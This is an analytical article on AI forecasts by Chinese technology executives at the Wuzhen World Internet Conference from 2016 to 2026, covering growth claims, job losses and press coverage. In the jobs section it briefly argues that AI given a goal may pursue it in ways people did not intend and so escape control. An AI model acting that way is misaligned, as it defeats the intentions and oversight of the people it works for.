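# Chinese technology executives on artificial intelligence at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, 2016–2026

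## The Wuzhen conference and the executives who speak there

The World Internet Conference is a China-led conference on the development and governance of the internet. It began in 2014, and its main yearly meeting, the Wuzhen Summit, takes place in Wuzhen, a canal town in Zhejiang province near Shanghai. Officials, foreign delegations and technology companies attend. Since 2016, the heads of China's largest technology companies have used the summit to predict how artificial intelligence will affect the economy, jobs and security, and to say how governments should handle it. Enough time has passed to check many of those statements. How much weight each one deserves depends partly on who runs the conference, who was speaking and how the remarks were published.

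The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Zhejiang government had organised the conference since 2014, according to EqualOcean's *World Internet Conference 2019 Highlights* (2019). On 12 July 2022 the conference became an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing. Its six initiators were GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association; China's national computer emergency response centre; the China Internet Network Information Center; Zhejiang Lab, a research institute; Alibaba; and Tencent (China Daily, 2024). Alibaba and Tencent, whose executives speak at the conference, therefore helped to found the body that hosts it. The regulator is still in charge. Zhuang Rongwen, the minister who heads it, also chairs the organisation (World Internet Conference, 2026).

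The early summits largely failed to achieve their diplomatic ambitions. In 2014 officials slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under delegates' hotel doors around midnight and wanted changes by 8 a.m. *China’s World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese digital policy, suggests that this may have ruined the event's chance of real international engagement at the start. President Xi Jinping attended in 2015. According to the technology news site TechNode (2019), foreign attention peaked in 2017, when Tim Cook of Apple and Sundar Pichai of Google attended, and most of Silicon Valley's giants stayed away during the trade war that followed. *China’s state-run World Internet Conference sees ‘quietest’ year ever amid coronavirus pandemic* (Xue and Hu, 2020) reports that just over 130 companies took part in 2020, down from more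 than 600 the year before.

It has since recovered. The 2026 summit ran from 2 to 5 November, and Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) puts attendance at about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions. Premier Li Qiang gave a keynote at the opening. There were 27 sub-forums and a trade fair. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports 671 exhibitors from 54 countries and regions at the fair. The official theme began with "Open Source and Openness". An open-source model here is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download, run and modify, even if its developer has not published all the data and code.

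### The speakers and what they sell

Robin Li co-founded and runs Baidu, China's leading search company. Its other businesses include AI chips, cloud computing, the ERNIE family of large models and a driverless taxi service operating in 28 cities, according to a company profile in China Daily's *WIC Wuzhen Summit* (2026). "Large model" is the usual Chinese term for a big general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots. Baidu also sells AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves. When Li forecasts that AI will transform an industry, he is usually forecasting demand for something Baidu sells.

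Alibaba has had several voices. Jack Ma, its best-known founder, was chairman until 2019. Eddie Wu is the chief executive and Joe Tsai, another co-founder, is the chairman. The company operates Taobao and Tmall, two of China's largest shopping platforms, and rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud. In 2023 Wu put the share of China's large models running on that cloud at around half, as Cheng and Ma (2023), in *Specialists offer peek at the future of AI*, reported. Alibaba also gives away its Qwen models. A free model earns no licence fee, but whoever adopts it needs computing power to run it, and Alibaba has that for sale. (Customers can run the models in their own data centres too, which Tsai presented as an advantage in 2026.)

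Pony Ma, who is not related to Jack Ma, founded and heads Tencent. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and makes much of its money from video games. It also has a cloud business and its own Hunyuan models. Zhou Hongyi founded 360, formerly Qihoo 360, which the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech moguls pledge support for Xi Jinping’s ‘common prosperity’ drive* calls the country's largest cybersecurity firm. Zhou nearly always talks about dangers, and 360 sells protection from them. His warnings therefore deserve the same skepticism as Li's optimism, though his commercial interest does not make them wrong.

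The newest arrivals are the Six Little Dragons, a nickname for six start-ups from Hangzhou, the provincial capital. DeepSeek makes open-source language models, Unitree and Deep Robotics build robots, BrainCo works on brain–computer interfaces, Manycore makes spatial-design software, and Game Science produced the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The six had their own panel in 2025. Unlike the older companies, DeepSeek says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks.

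The conference also gives awards to many of these companies. Its 2019 technology awards went to Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, among others. In 2026 Baidu and Tencent were among 15 companies to receive its Distinguished Contribution Award, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026).

### Who came, and when the founders stopped

In 2016 all four of the older generation took part. *What did the big names say during the 3rd WIC?* (Zhu, 2016) reports that Jack Ma spoke at the opening ceremony on 16 November. Robin Li spoke at the plenary session the same day, according to China Daily's *第三届世界互联网大会 大佬们说了啥* (2016). Pony Ma and Zhou Hongyi also took part, according to *激辩互联网发展“下一站”* by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社).

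The evidence for 2017 is thinner. TechNode mentions Pony Ma at that year's much-discussed banquets. *What should you know about the 5th WIC in Wuzhen?* (2018), from the state broadcaster CGTN, says that he, Jack Ma and Li come every year, which supports Jack Ma's and Li's attendance in 2017 but doesn't show that either gave a speech.

Jack Ma evidently attended the opening day of the 2018 conference without speaking. A Bloomberg report in the Macau Daily Times noted that he was not on that day's programme, but Caixin Global (2018) published a photograph of him at the conference that day. The South China Morning Post's *Digital economy and AI key to China’s post-internet future* reported that Pony Ma spoke at the opening and Li on the following day.

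Pony Ma did not attend in 2019, and no later appearance by him is confirmed. Jack Ma's last confirmed visit was that year, according to the South China Morning Post (which Alibaba owns). The government's campaign against the technology companies began in late 2020, a year after Pony Ma's absence and after Jack Ma had retired as Alibaba's chairman, so the timing only loosely supports it as an explanation. Li spoke in 2019 and 2023, but his attendance in the years between and since is unconfirmed. Zhou attended most regularly of the four. Global Times' *Wuzhen Summit kicks off at 10th anniversary* (2023) reported that he was attending for the tenth year running, and Zheng's *Alibaba CEO, Other Tech Tycoons Debate Future of AI at Internet Conference* (2024) reported that he spoke again in 2024. His attendance in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed.

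Hired managers replaced the founders as speakers. Daniel Zhang, then Alibaba's chief executive, spoke every year from 2019 to 2022, according to reports on each year's conference: China Daily's *Quotes from internet tycoons and investors at WIC* (2019), a Reuters report by Yang and Horwitz on 2020, Bloomberg's *China’s Humbled Tech Tycoons Pledge Allegiance to Xi’s Vision* on 2021, and China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022). Eddie Wu followed him, and *World Internet Conference 2025 Convenes* (Zhu, 2025) still lists him as a speaker. Tencent sent its chief operating officer, Ren Yuxin, in 2019 and has sent senior vice-presidents since. The one in 2026 was Xi Dan, whom 邬, 孙 and colleagues (2026) quote for Xinhua in *以开源之钥 启互联新篇*. Joe Tsai's speech that year put an Alibaba founder back on the stage.

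| Year | Baidu | Alibaba | Tencent | 360 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Robin Li spoke | Jack Ma spoke | Pony Ma took part | Zhou Hongyi took part | Zhu; China Daily; 新华社 |
| 2017 | Li probably attended | Jack Ma probably attended | Pony Ma attended | Zhou attended | CGTN; TechNode; Global Times |
| 2018 | Li spoke | Jack Ma attended | Pony Ma spoke | Zhou attended | South China Morning Post; Caixin Global |
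| 2019 | Li spoke | Daniel Zhang spoke; Jack Ma attended | Ren Yuxin spoke | Zhou spoke | China Daily; South China Morning Post |
| 2020 | Unconfirmed | Zhang spoke | Unconfirmed | Zhou attended | Yang and Horwitz; Global Times |
| 2021 | Unconfirmed | Zhang spoke | Guo Kaitian spoke | Zhou spoke | Bloomberg; South China Morning Post |
| 2022 | Unconfirmed | Zhang spoke | Unconfirmed | Zhou attended | China Daily; Global Times |
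| 2023 | Li spoke | Eddie Wu spoke | Guo spoke | Zhou attended | Cheng and Ma; Global Times |
| 2024 | Unconfirmed | Wu spoke | Unconfirmed | Zhou spoke | Zheng |
| 2025 | Unconfirmed | Wu on speaker list | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Zhu |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed | Joe Tsai spoke | Xi Dan took part | Unconfirmed | 邬 and colleagues |

### Speeches, panels and press summaries

A keynote in Wuzhen is a prepared text, often delivered in front of state leaders at an event that the speaker's own regulator organises. In 2018 Pony Ma told delegates that China would fulfil its dream of becoming a technology power. By then Tencent had gone months without official approval to earn money from a new game, and had lost more than $200 billion in market value since the government began a campaign against gaming addiction.

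In October 2020 Jack Ma publicly accused regulators of stifling innovation. In early November they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due. New draft antitrust rules were a widespread concern when the conference met later that month, but Yang and Horwitz heard only one keynote speaker, Daniel Zhang, mention the subject. He called the tighter oversight "very timely and necessary". In 2021 Zhang and Tencent's Guo Kaitian both endorsed Xi's "common prosperity" policy at the conference. By then the Cyberspace Administration could veto foreign listings by any company with more than a million users.

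An executive in that position would praise official policy whether or not he believed in it, so the praise is very weak evidence of what he thinks, though it doesn't prove that he was insincere. A number, a dated product plan or an admission that hurts the speaker's own case is much stronger evidence.

Panels leave more room for such things, though organisers can stage a panel too. DigiChina describes a 2017 session at which the heads of half a dozen AI start-ups touched a screen together and set off a light show. The 2026 "AI Wuzhen Dialogue" was better. Wang Jian, director of Zhejiang Lab, put three questions to four guests over nearly an hour: the engineer Gao Xi of DeepSeek, Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen team, Feng Wen of the model developer MiniMax, and John Higgins, who heads an international AI governance association. 贾 (2026) reports in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, written for China Youth Daily,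 that Liu bluntly criticised tiered access, the proposal to restrict access to a model according to how capable it is. That exchange is hard to imagine in an opening ceremony. Still, all three companies on the panel release open-source models, and nobody was there to defend keeping models closed.

The organisers also choose the theme, so it is risky to infer a trend from the speeches. 经济参考报's *乌镇峰会“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026) notes that "open source" became a core term of the theme for the first time in 2026, and executives talked about it that year. That alone would be weak evidence of their priorities. Wu's announcement in Wuzhen in 2023 that Alibaba would release a 72-billion-parameter model as open source is better evidence, because the theme that year was about inclusion and resilience.

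Some speeches have transcripts, such as Zhang's 2021 address, which the South China Morning Post quoted from the one on the conference's website. For much of the rest, readers have only summaries, largely from state media, and the English ones are also translations. Summarizing can change the meaning. In 2019 China Daily reported that Robin Li said AI would make people "immortal", but it didn't explain how. TechNode's one-line summary specified that this would be through digital storage, which is a far more modest idea.

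Even direct quotations are not always exact. Xinhua reported that Tsai called in 2026 for a sustainable and inclusive "intelligent era" (智能时代). The state-run Guangming website (光明网) prints the same sentence in quotation marks in *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？* (2026), but with the last two words swapped (时代智能), which means roughly "intelligence of the era". The swap is surely a harmless slip.

The differences between reports of the panel matter more. In 光明网's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), Gao concedes that releasing models openly may worsen the safety problems that AI causes. 贾 reports a milder version, in which Gao acknowledges the risks of open models but stresses that closed ones carry risks too. 经济参考报 quotes Gao only on the benefits of openness and omits Liu's admission that open models have additional safety problems. Someone who read only the 经济参考报 report would think the developers had no worries about releasing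 their models.

A quotation may also come from another event. Many well-known remarks by these men come from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Jack Ma and Pony Ma spoke in 2018, according to Pandaily's *China's Top Tech Entrepreneurs Gather at the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2018). The World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin and the World Internet Conference are both abbreviated as WIC. *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023) is about Zhou Hongyi at the Tianjin event, since the seventh World Internet Conference took place in 2020, during the pandemic. The Wuzhen organisation also now holds meetings elsewhere under its own name. At one of these, the Nishan Dialogue in Shandong province, Robin Li called in June 2023 for technical progress to be coordinated with safety controls (China Daily, 2023).

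## The claim that AI will drive economic growth

The executives' most consistent position is that AI will replace the internet as the main source of economic growth. Their best argument for it is a comparison with electricity, which mattered less as an industry of its own than as a way for other industries to produce more with the same labour. Guangming Daily's *我们不预测未来，我们改变未来* (2016) reports that Zhang Yaqin, then Baidu's president, made the comparison in Wuzhen that year. Jack Ma used a version of it in 2017, and Eddie Wu used another in 2024. If they are right, AI companies' sales are a poor measure of AI's value, because most of the benefit will appear in other companies' accounts. The benefit may also come late, since most of electricity's productivity gains in American factories came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

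### Robin Li and the end of the mobile internet

In November 2016 Robin Li told the plenary session that the era of the mobile internet had ended. In Zhu's English summary, he said that no new "unicorn", a start-up worth more than $1 billion, could appear in that market. His claim is more qualified in the Chinese text in Guangming Daily. He said that people would keep using their phones to get online, but that a company that was still small or did not yet exist could no longer grow to that size on the mobile boom, because more than half the population was already online and the market had settled down. He saw AI as the next opportunity.

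He explained his reasoning a year later. According to TechNode's summary of his 2017 remarks, internet companies had grown because there were more users, each user spent more time online and there was more information to find. The supply of new users was now running low, so growth would have to come from better technology.

That is sensible, but the forecast about unicorns was wrong. Qutoutiao, a news app launched in June 2016, was worth more than $1 billion when it listed on Nasdaq in September 2018. Pinduoduo, a shopping app founded in 2015, had listed there two months earlier at more than $20 billion, though it is a weaker counterexample because it was already growing fast in 2016. Its founder, Colin Huang, spoke in Wuzhen in November 2018 and predicted that AI and 5G would transform farming, according to the South China Morning Post.

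Li could answer, with some justification, that the successful new apps relied on AI to choose what each user saw. 环球网 (2018), a state-media website, noted that ByteDance had won a good deal of the market with AI-driven news and short-video feeds. But in that case AI and the mobile internet were not successive eras, since AI's first big commercial success in China was to make phone apps more absorbing.

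Li also had reasons to want the mobile era to end. The China Internet Network Information Center's *2016年中国网民搜索行为调查报告* (2017), based on a survey in late 2016, found that phone apps were drawing people away from search engines, Baidu's main business. According to Pandaily's *Robin Li*, Li later admitted that Baidu had failed to prepare for the mobile internet in 2011 and 2012, and that this had frightened him a little.

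Baidu exhibited a driverless car in Wuzhen in 2016. An employee at the trade fair told Guangming Daily that the company planned commercial use in 2019 and mass production in 2021. The first date held up fairly well. In September 2019 Baidu received one of China's first commercial licences for self-driving vehicles, in Wuhan, and began a trial taxi service with 45 cars in Changsha. The service has since spread far beyond Changsha. The second date is harder to judge because the forecast did not specify a number of cars. Even so, the employee's forecast proved more accurate than the one the chief executive gave on stage.

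### Data, industry and basic science

Jack Ma put the claim in Marxist vocabulary in December 2017, saying that over the next 30 years data would become the means of production and computing the productive force. In other words, companies would use computing to turn data into something worth paying for. He also said that a business that stayed unconnected would be worse off than one that had gone without electricity in the previous 30 years. This wording follows People's Daily's *互联网会变什么样？* (2017). TechNode has "algorithm" where the Chinese has "computing" (计算), a difference that matters a little because Alibaba rents out computing power. Two months before Ma's remarks, the company had promised 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, for a research academy, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Jack Ma Lays Out Hopes, Vision for Alibaba DAMO Academy* (2017).

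Unlike Li, who spoke of eras, Ma named the inputs that growth would depend on. But he did not say how much growth to expect, so his formula is more useful as an explanation of where Alibaba was investing than as a forecast.

Pony Ma was more concerned with existing industries. He told the 2017 conference that the digital economy would merge with the "real economy" rather than replace it. The "real economy" is the Chinese policy term for manufacturing, farming and other businesses outside finance and the internet. He predicted that every industry would eventually use AI in the cloud to process its data. In 2018 he said that most industries had not yet digitised and offered Tencent as their assistant. Tencent had just set up a business group for cloud computing and "smart industries". 环球网's *马化腾发起设立科学探索奖* (2018) points out that games and related services brought in about 60% of Tencent's revenue.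 The government's campaign against gaming was squeezing that business, so industrial customers were an obvious second source of income.

Unlike the others, he also said that new technologies such as AI depend on mathematics, physics and chemistry, and that breakthroughs in those fields "won't happen out of thin air". On 9 November, the last day of the 2018 conference, Tencent announced a prize fund of 1 billion yuan (US$140 million) for young researchers. Xinhua's *Tencent, Chinese scientists initiate award program to prompt sci-tech development* (2018) reports that 50 scientists under 45 will win each year and that each will receive 600,000 yuan annually for five years. Each year's winners would receive 150 million yuan in total, so the fund could pay for six groups.

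Tencent's spending on the prize suggests more commitment than a speech would. But the prize also suited a government that wanted more basic research, at a time when Tencent badly needed official goodwill, so it is hard to tell whether the company acted out of conviction or to please officials. Such research would take many years to affect economic growth, and the effect might be impossible to trace.

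### The smart economy and the smartphone

In 2018 Li widened his claim, saying that the AI era would unfold over the next three to five decades and "completely change most industries", the South China Morning Post reported. On the same occasion he and Pony Ma disagreed about brain–computer interfaces; such specific disagreements were rare in Wuzhen. Ma expected the interfaces to let people communicate without talking, while Li thought this was a long way off and that sitting together in silence would be boring. Li had more hope for medicine, where he thought AI combined with biology could lengthen human life.

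Li has been right about brain-computer interfaces so far. BrainCo, which makes them, opened its talk at the 2026 summit with a young man playing the piano with a prosthetic hand he controlled by thought. Its founder, Han Bicheng, said the company had helped more than 10,000 disabled people return to everyday life, according to 光明网's *让人工智能用得起、用得好* (2026). That is a real achievement, but far from silent conversation. Han hopes to make the technology an everyday way of interacting within five years, so the disagreement may be settled by 2031.

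Li's forecast about lifespan gives no date or figure, so nothing could refute it. He had less to gain from it than from most of his predictions. That month Baidu was mainly promoting driverless vehicles, a voice assistant and systems for running cities, as 环球网's *百度世界交出AI应用成绩单* (2018) describes, though the company also listed medicine among the industries it served.

In 2019 Li named his idea the "smart economy". He said the digital economy had passed through three phases (personal computers, the internet on those computers, and the mobile internet) and was entering a fourth, which AI would drive and which would become the key engine of global growth. He put the first three phases at 31 trillion yuan, or a third of China's GDP, according to Global Times' *Baidu CEO sees ‘smart economy’ as new champion of growth* (2019). The figure came from the Cyberspace Administration. It measures the size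 of digital business by 2018 and isn't evidence that AI would make the economy grow faster, because Li was using it to describe the phases before AI.

Baidu needed a fourth phase because its search business was slowing, it had made a loss in the first quarter and its shares had fallen 36% that year. Zhang reported in *Baidu’s founder and CEO paints bullish outlook for AI investments* that staff had been told to fly economy class and use fewer paper towels. Baidu had invested heavily in the three things Li said the smart economy would change: how people and machines interact, IT infrastructure and the forms that business takes.

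Baidu's CEO, Robin Li, also predicted that people would rely less on their phones over the next 20 years. According to Yicai Global, his reason was that smart speakers, wearables and other devices would multiply and people would interact with them more naturally. Baidu sold voice software for such devices. Li had made the same prediction at another event in April, according to Ecns.cn's *Baidu CEO* (2019). Lei Jun of Xiaomi announced plans for ten new 5G phones in his speech at the same conference.

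Li's 20-year forecast runs until 2039, but the figures so far are against it. China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, says that internet traffic on phones grew 18% in 2026, twice the rate of the year before, and its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, credits AI with the acceleration (孙, 2026, *2026移动网络大会观察*). Traffic measures data, not dependence, so sharper video could raise it even if people picked up their phones less often. Still, AI has so far given people more to do on their phones, while Li predicted that they would come to depend on them less.

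### From connection to productivity

The claim changed with the arrival of large models. In his first public speech as Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu told the 2023 summit that AI was becoming the key to innovation in China's digital economy, according to TechNode's *Alibaba to transform into an open tech platform, says CEO* (2023). In 2024 he went further, saying that the internet had created value for 30 years mainly by connecting people, goods, information and services, and that over the next 30 AI would "comprehensively enhance productivity across the globe" (English wording from Alibaba's statement, quoted in Jiang, *Alibaba CEO highlights AI advancement at China’s internet forum*, 2024). He expected this to create far more value than connection had.

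A shopping platform helps a buyer find a factory but doesn't change how the factory makes its goods. A model that can design a part or write software changes how much each worker produces. Wu's claim is therefore more demanding than Li's, because workers have to produce more for it to be true, while a shift of money and attention to AI is enough for a new "era" to arrive.

Wu argued that low prices would make this happen. Cheap electricity had brought about the age of electrification, he said, and cheap computing would do the same for AI. Alibaba had cut what it charged developers to use its Qwen model by 97% in a year, to as little as 0.5 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Supplying cheap computing to developers who build on Qwen was also Alibaba's business plan. Developers had already built more than 78,000 models on Qwen, according to *Eddie Wu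 pointed out Alibaba's new direction in AI* (Liu, 2024).

The price is the easiest claim in the speech to verify, because any customer could check it against a bill. Wu attributed the fall to scale and better technology. But sellers also cut prices to win customers, so a 97% fall in price does not necessarily mean that costs fell as much.

At the same summit, Zhou Hongyi said that general-purpose models were amazing at first but, under careful questioning, turned out to know too little about particular businesses. *AI holds key to internet sector's evolution* (Cheng, 2024) reported that he wanted Chinese companies to train models on the data of specific industries rather than copy the Americans' pursuit of size. By one official count, China already had 36% of the world's 1,328 large models, so it was not short of supply. If Zhou was right, cheap tokens are only the start, and each company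 must then do slow and expensive work of its own. Similarly, factories had to rearrange their machines before electric motors paid off.

Other speakers in 2024 mostly listed uses for AI. Chen Tianshi of Cambricon, which designs AI chips, expected faster drug research, better diagnosis, personal tutoring and robots to look after the elderly, according to Zheng. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, said that AI would dominate the internet sector within five to ten years and was likely to transform every niche of it. His is one of the few forecasts with a near deadline. Wu's 30 years run until 2054 and Jack Ma's until 2047, while Li's AI era could last until 2068, so those forecasts can't be judged yet.

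In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 90% adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2030. *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that Wu told that year's summit he had full confidence in the target. He was also raising Alibaba's spending on a "super AI cloud", which he described as the next generation of computer, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). A national drive for adoption would increase demand for that cloud.

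Liu Qiangdong, the founder of the online retailer JD.com, said robots had replaced 90% of the former workforce at a new sorting centre in Beijing. If the centre handles as many parcels as before, that is a large gain in output per worker at one site. According to a City News Service summary, Liu then predicted benefits for the whole economy. Unmanned delivery would cut logistics costs and so raise profits, which would lead to higher wages and more confident consumers, and people might eventually work one day a week.

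The weak step in the argument is the one from profits to wages. A company that needs only a tenth of its sorters has no obvious reason to raise the pay of those it keeps, and those who leave gain only if cheaper delivery brings them lower prices or better jobs. Even if productivity rises as Liu expects, most of the benefit could go to shareholders.

### Adoption in 2026

By 2026 the speakers were talking less about the size of models and more about their use in factories, hospitals and schools. Beijing Daily's *聚焦新议题* (2026) summed up their shared view that AI should be judged by whether it produces measurable, replicable value in real industries. That is the right standard, but the figures the executives presented at Wuzhen do not meet it.

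Chen Zhongyue gave the biggest figures. He said that more than 500 million of China Mobile's billion-plus customers use "smart services" of some kind, and that the company serves over 10 million businesses through its mobile network and its industrial platform, Tiangong. The first number is impressive even if the definition is generous, because it is about half the customers of a company that reaches most of the country. But it counts someone who asks an assistant for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. The second number combines the platform with the ordinary mobile network, so it may include many firms that buy little more than phone service.

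China Mobile has its own reasons to stress adoption. Its net profit fell 4.2% in the first quarter of 2026, and it was speeding up a shift from selling data traffic to selling tokens, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻 (2026), a business newspaper. Computing is the fastest-growing part of its investment. It began building three gigawatt-scale computing parks in 2026 and plans two more in 2027. A few days after the summit, Chen said at an industry conference that companies should judge computing by what it produces, not only by what they spend on it.

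User numbers and construction can't show whether Wu is right about productivity. Half the population could use AI every day while output per worker hardly rose, and a few heavily automated industries could raise it with very few users. A better test would be to measure output per hour before and after companies adopted AI, and check whether it grew faster than at similar companies that didn't. Alibaba is well placed to try a version of this because, by 2024, 60% of the companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges used its cloud. Their accounts are public, and Alibaba knows which of them buy its AI.

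## Whether AI will take jobs and stay under human control

Speakers in Wuzhen have disagreed most sharply about whether companies will use any productivity gains from AI to produce more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people. In 2017 Jack Ma told the conference that people would keep their work and their control over machines. In 2025 Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, said there that AI may replace most jobs within 20 years, and that technology companies would then have to protect human safety.

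### Jack Ma in Wuzhen and elsewhere

Ma said in December 2017 that new technology does not put people out of work but lets them do more valuable things, so that their work "evolves". *What do Internet tycoons talk about when they talk about the internet?* (Chen Xiaoshu, 2017) reports that he ruled out job losses only "in the long term". According to People's Daily, Ma also said that people should be confident they can control machines, because machines have no soul and no faith. TechNode reports that he thought machines also lacked values and "unique creativity".

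Ma's argument that AI will stay under control because it has no soul doesn't work, since a forest fire has no soul and can still get out of control. He needed a further premise, that only something with its own purposes can escape control. This is doubtful, because software that is given a goal may reach it in ways people did not want. His point about creativity is better because it can be tested. It also supports his view of jobs, since people who have ideas that machines can't have will always have something to sell.

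Jack Ma was much gloomier in Zhengzhou in April 2017. According to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral, he told an entrepreneurs' conference that the next 30 years would bring "much more pain than happiness", with social conflict in every industry, and that longer lives and better AI were likely to mean fewer jobs. *Alibaba’s Jack Ma Expects the World to Experience Decades of ‘Pain’* (Cendrowski, 2017) reported that he also expected the internet to create millions of jobs, but only if countries changed how they educate people.

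In New York in September, Ma said that because of AI and robots, manufacturing was "no longer the main engine of creating jobs", and that services would take its place. He said technology would destroy many jobs and create many others, but that it was an open question whether people would be qualified for the new ones. WRAL TechWire (2017) has the fullest account of these remarks. De Vynck (2017), in *Jack Ma says stop looking to manufacturing growth for jobs*, noted that this view suited Alibaba, which wanted small businesses to sell through its platforms. In Hangzhou in October, Ma called fears about lost jobs and inequality "empty worries", according to the South China Morning Post's *The simple reason technology will never replace humans, according to Jack Ma*.

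These statements are compatible, since 30 years of pain could be followed by plenty of work. But 30 years is most of a working life. The reports of Ma's Wuzhen speech mention neither the pain nor the need to change education first, so anyone who knows only that speech will think he was more confident than he was.

### Robin Li and "eternal life"

In 2019 Li said that AI "will not destroy human beings but will give people eternal life". He meant that people could store everything they had said and done, and even their memories, emotions and consciousness, on disks or in the cloud, and that machines could learn how each person thought. Zhang quotes him as saying that when a new problem came up, people could "talk to future generations across time and space".

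So a grandchild might one day ask a dead grandmother for advice and get an answer in her style. Much of that is plausible, because a language model can already imitate someone whose writings it has learned from. But nobody knows how to store a consciousness, and without that the grandmother herself would not live any longer. None of this supports the first half of Li's sentence either, because a machine that kept perfect records of dead people could still be dangerous.

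Li was as reassuring as Ma about jobs. According to China Daily, he said at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin in May 2023 that large models would create new jobs rather than reduce employment, and that stagnation was a greater danger to humanity than the uncertainty innovation brings.

### Chen Deli's warning

On 7 November 2025 the Six Little Dragons shared a stage in Wuzhen for the first time. Five companies sent their founders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent Chen, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). Chen is a senior researcher, not an executive, so his forecast may be his own view more than company policy. When the moderator, Wang Jian, asked him how open source could help AI benefit society, Chen talked about the risks instead.

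Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, which calls him Victor Chen, gives his forecast in three stages. The next three to five years would be a "honeymoon phase" between people and AI, when AI could not do many jobs alone but people could do more with its help. Companies should then be "evangelists" who make the technology cheap and easy to use. In five to ten years, AI would start to replace some jobs, and companies should become "whistleblowers" who tell the public which jobs will go first and which skills will lose value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace most jobs and shake the social order. Companies should then be "guardians of humanity" who, at a minimum, protect human safety and help rebuild that order.

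Chen placed the loss of most jobs in the last of his stages, and any account that says he predicted it within ten years combines his second and third stages. *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, gives the correct dates. But it says AI will take over "the rest of work" in the last stage, where the transcript says "most jobs".

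Chen expected this revolution to be worse than the industrial one because earlier machines only assisted human intelligence, so workers who lost one job could move to another that needed a human mind. If AI becomes smarter than people, he argued, workers will no longer have that option. This argument is serious but incomplete, because employers also care about cost, and customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is more skilled. People might therefore keep their jobs but lose much of their pay, an outcome Chen did not discuss.

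He said AI was brilliant at some hard tasks and oddly bad at some easy ones because a model's parameters are fixed after training, so it can't go on learning as a person does. He expected researchers to solve this within 10 to 20 years, and pointed out that ChatGPT had gone from failing at school arithmetic to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in three years. That rapid progress came without continual learning, so it is only indirect evidence that researchers will solve the problem in the time he expected.

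Chen said that nobody could really stop or slow the development of AGI, because some company will always push ahead, and the largest profits will come from replacing human labour. This explains why the industry won't stop, but not why Chen should help it along, unless DeepSeek would handle the result better than its rivals. He also suggested that the revolution will have succeeded when it has replaced the vast majority of jobs. He called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society.

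The same reasoning weakens his proposal. If companies profit from replacing workers, they have an incentive not to disclose which workers are next, and Chen suggested no way to make them do so. He also assigned the warnings to years when jobs would already be disappearing, though warnings are most useful before then. A year later in Wuzhen, his DeepSeek colleague Gao Xi said that if AGI was more than ten years away he would want it in one year, and if it was one year away he would want it tomorrow, as 贾 reported. If AGI arrived that soon, the years Chen set aside for warnings would disappear.

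### What the other panellists said

Huang Xiaohuang of Manycore gave the most telling evidence. He said his company had thought creative office jobs were very secure, but large models were now reducing them, which meant fewer human customers for its design software. From 2022 to 2023 the company therefore switched from charging people to charging machines, which he expects to outnumber people ten to one. Huang had a product to promote, having launched one for industrial robots the day before, but he had also redirected his whole company because of this belief. His account suggests that Chen's second stage began years early in at least one trade.

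The two robot makers gave reasons to think manual work will last longer. Wang Xingxing of Unitree said that manufacturers could not pool their data because every robot is different, and that they had not agreed whether to put the camera on the hand, the head or the chest. Zhu Qiuguo of Deep Robotics thought robots might enter factories and homes in large numbers in five to ten years, but doubted that current models could handle long, uncertain two-handed tasks. Robot makers have little to gain from admitting these limits, so their statements are fairly credible. But a company can replace manual workers without a humanlike robot, as JD.com's sorting centre shows.

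Han Bicheng of BrainCo talked mostly about medicine.

Feng Ji of Game Science disagreed with Chen directly. His main fear was that a few companies would monopolise AI, and he said DeepSeek had made him more optimistic because it gave its technology away and charged developers a tenth of the usual price or less. He also described a musician who uses AI to write songs and film the videos, and who publishes several a week, when a team once needed months to make one. The transcript prints this passage under Chen's name, but it continues Feng's list of two challenges and is almost certainly his. Feng meant the story to be encouraging, and it is for the musician, but the rest of the team might see it as a threat to their jobs.

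Wang Jian closed by saying that people used to discuss whom AI would replace, whereas this panel had discussed whom it could help. His summary passed over Chen's prediction, earlier in the session, that most work would end.

### Reactions and later answers

The warning drew attention partly because DeepSeek says little in public. Liang's only public appearance since the company became famous in January had been a meeting with Xi Jinping in February. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, a Bloomberg column, argued that the warning deserved even more attention because it touched on a subject that Beijing "has spent years trying to bury". DeepSeek gave the warning at a government-organised conference, at a time when the government was promoting the company as a symbol of national strength.

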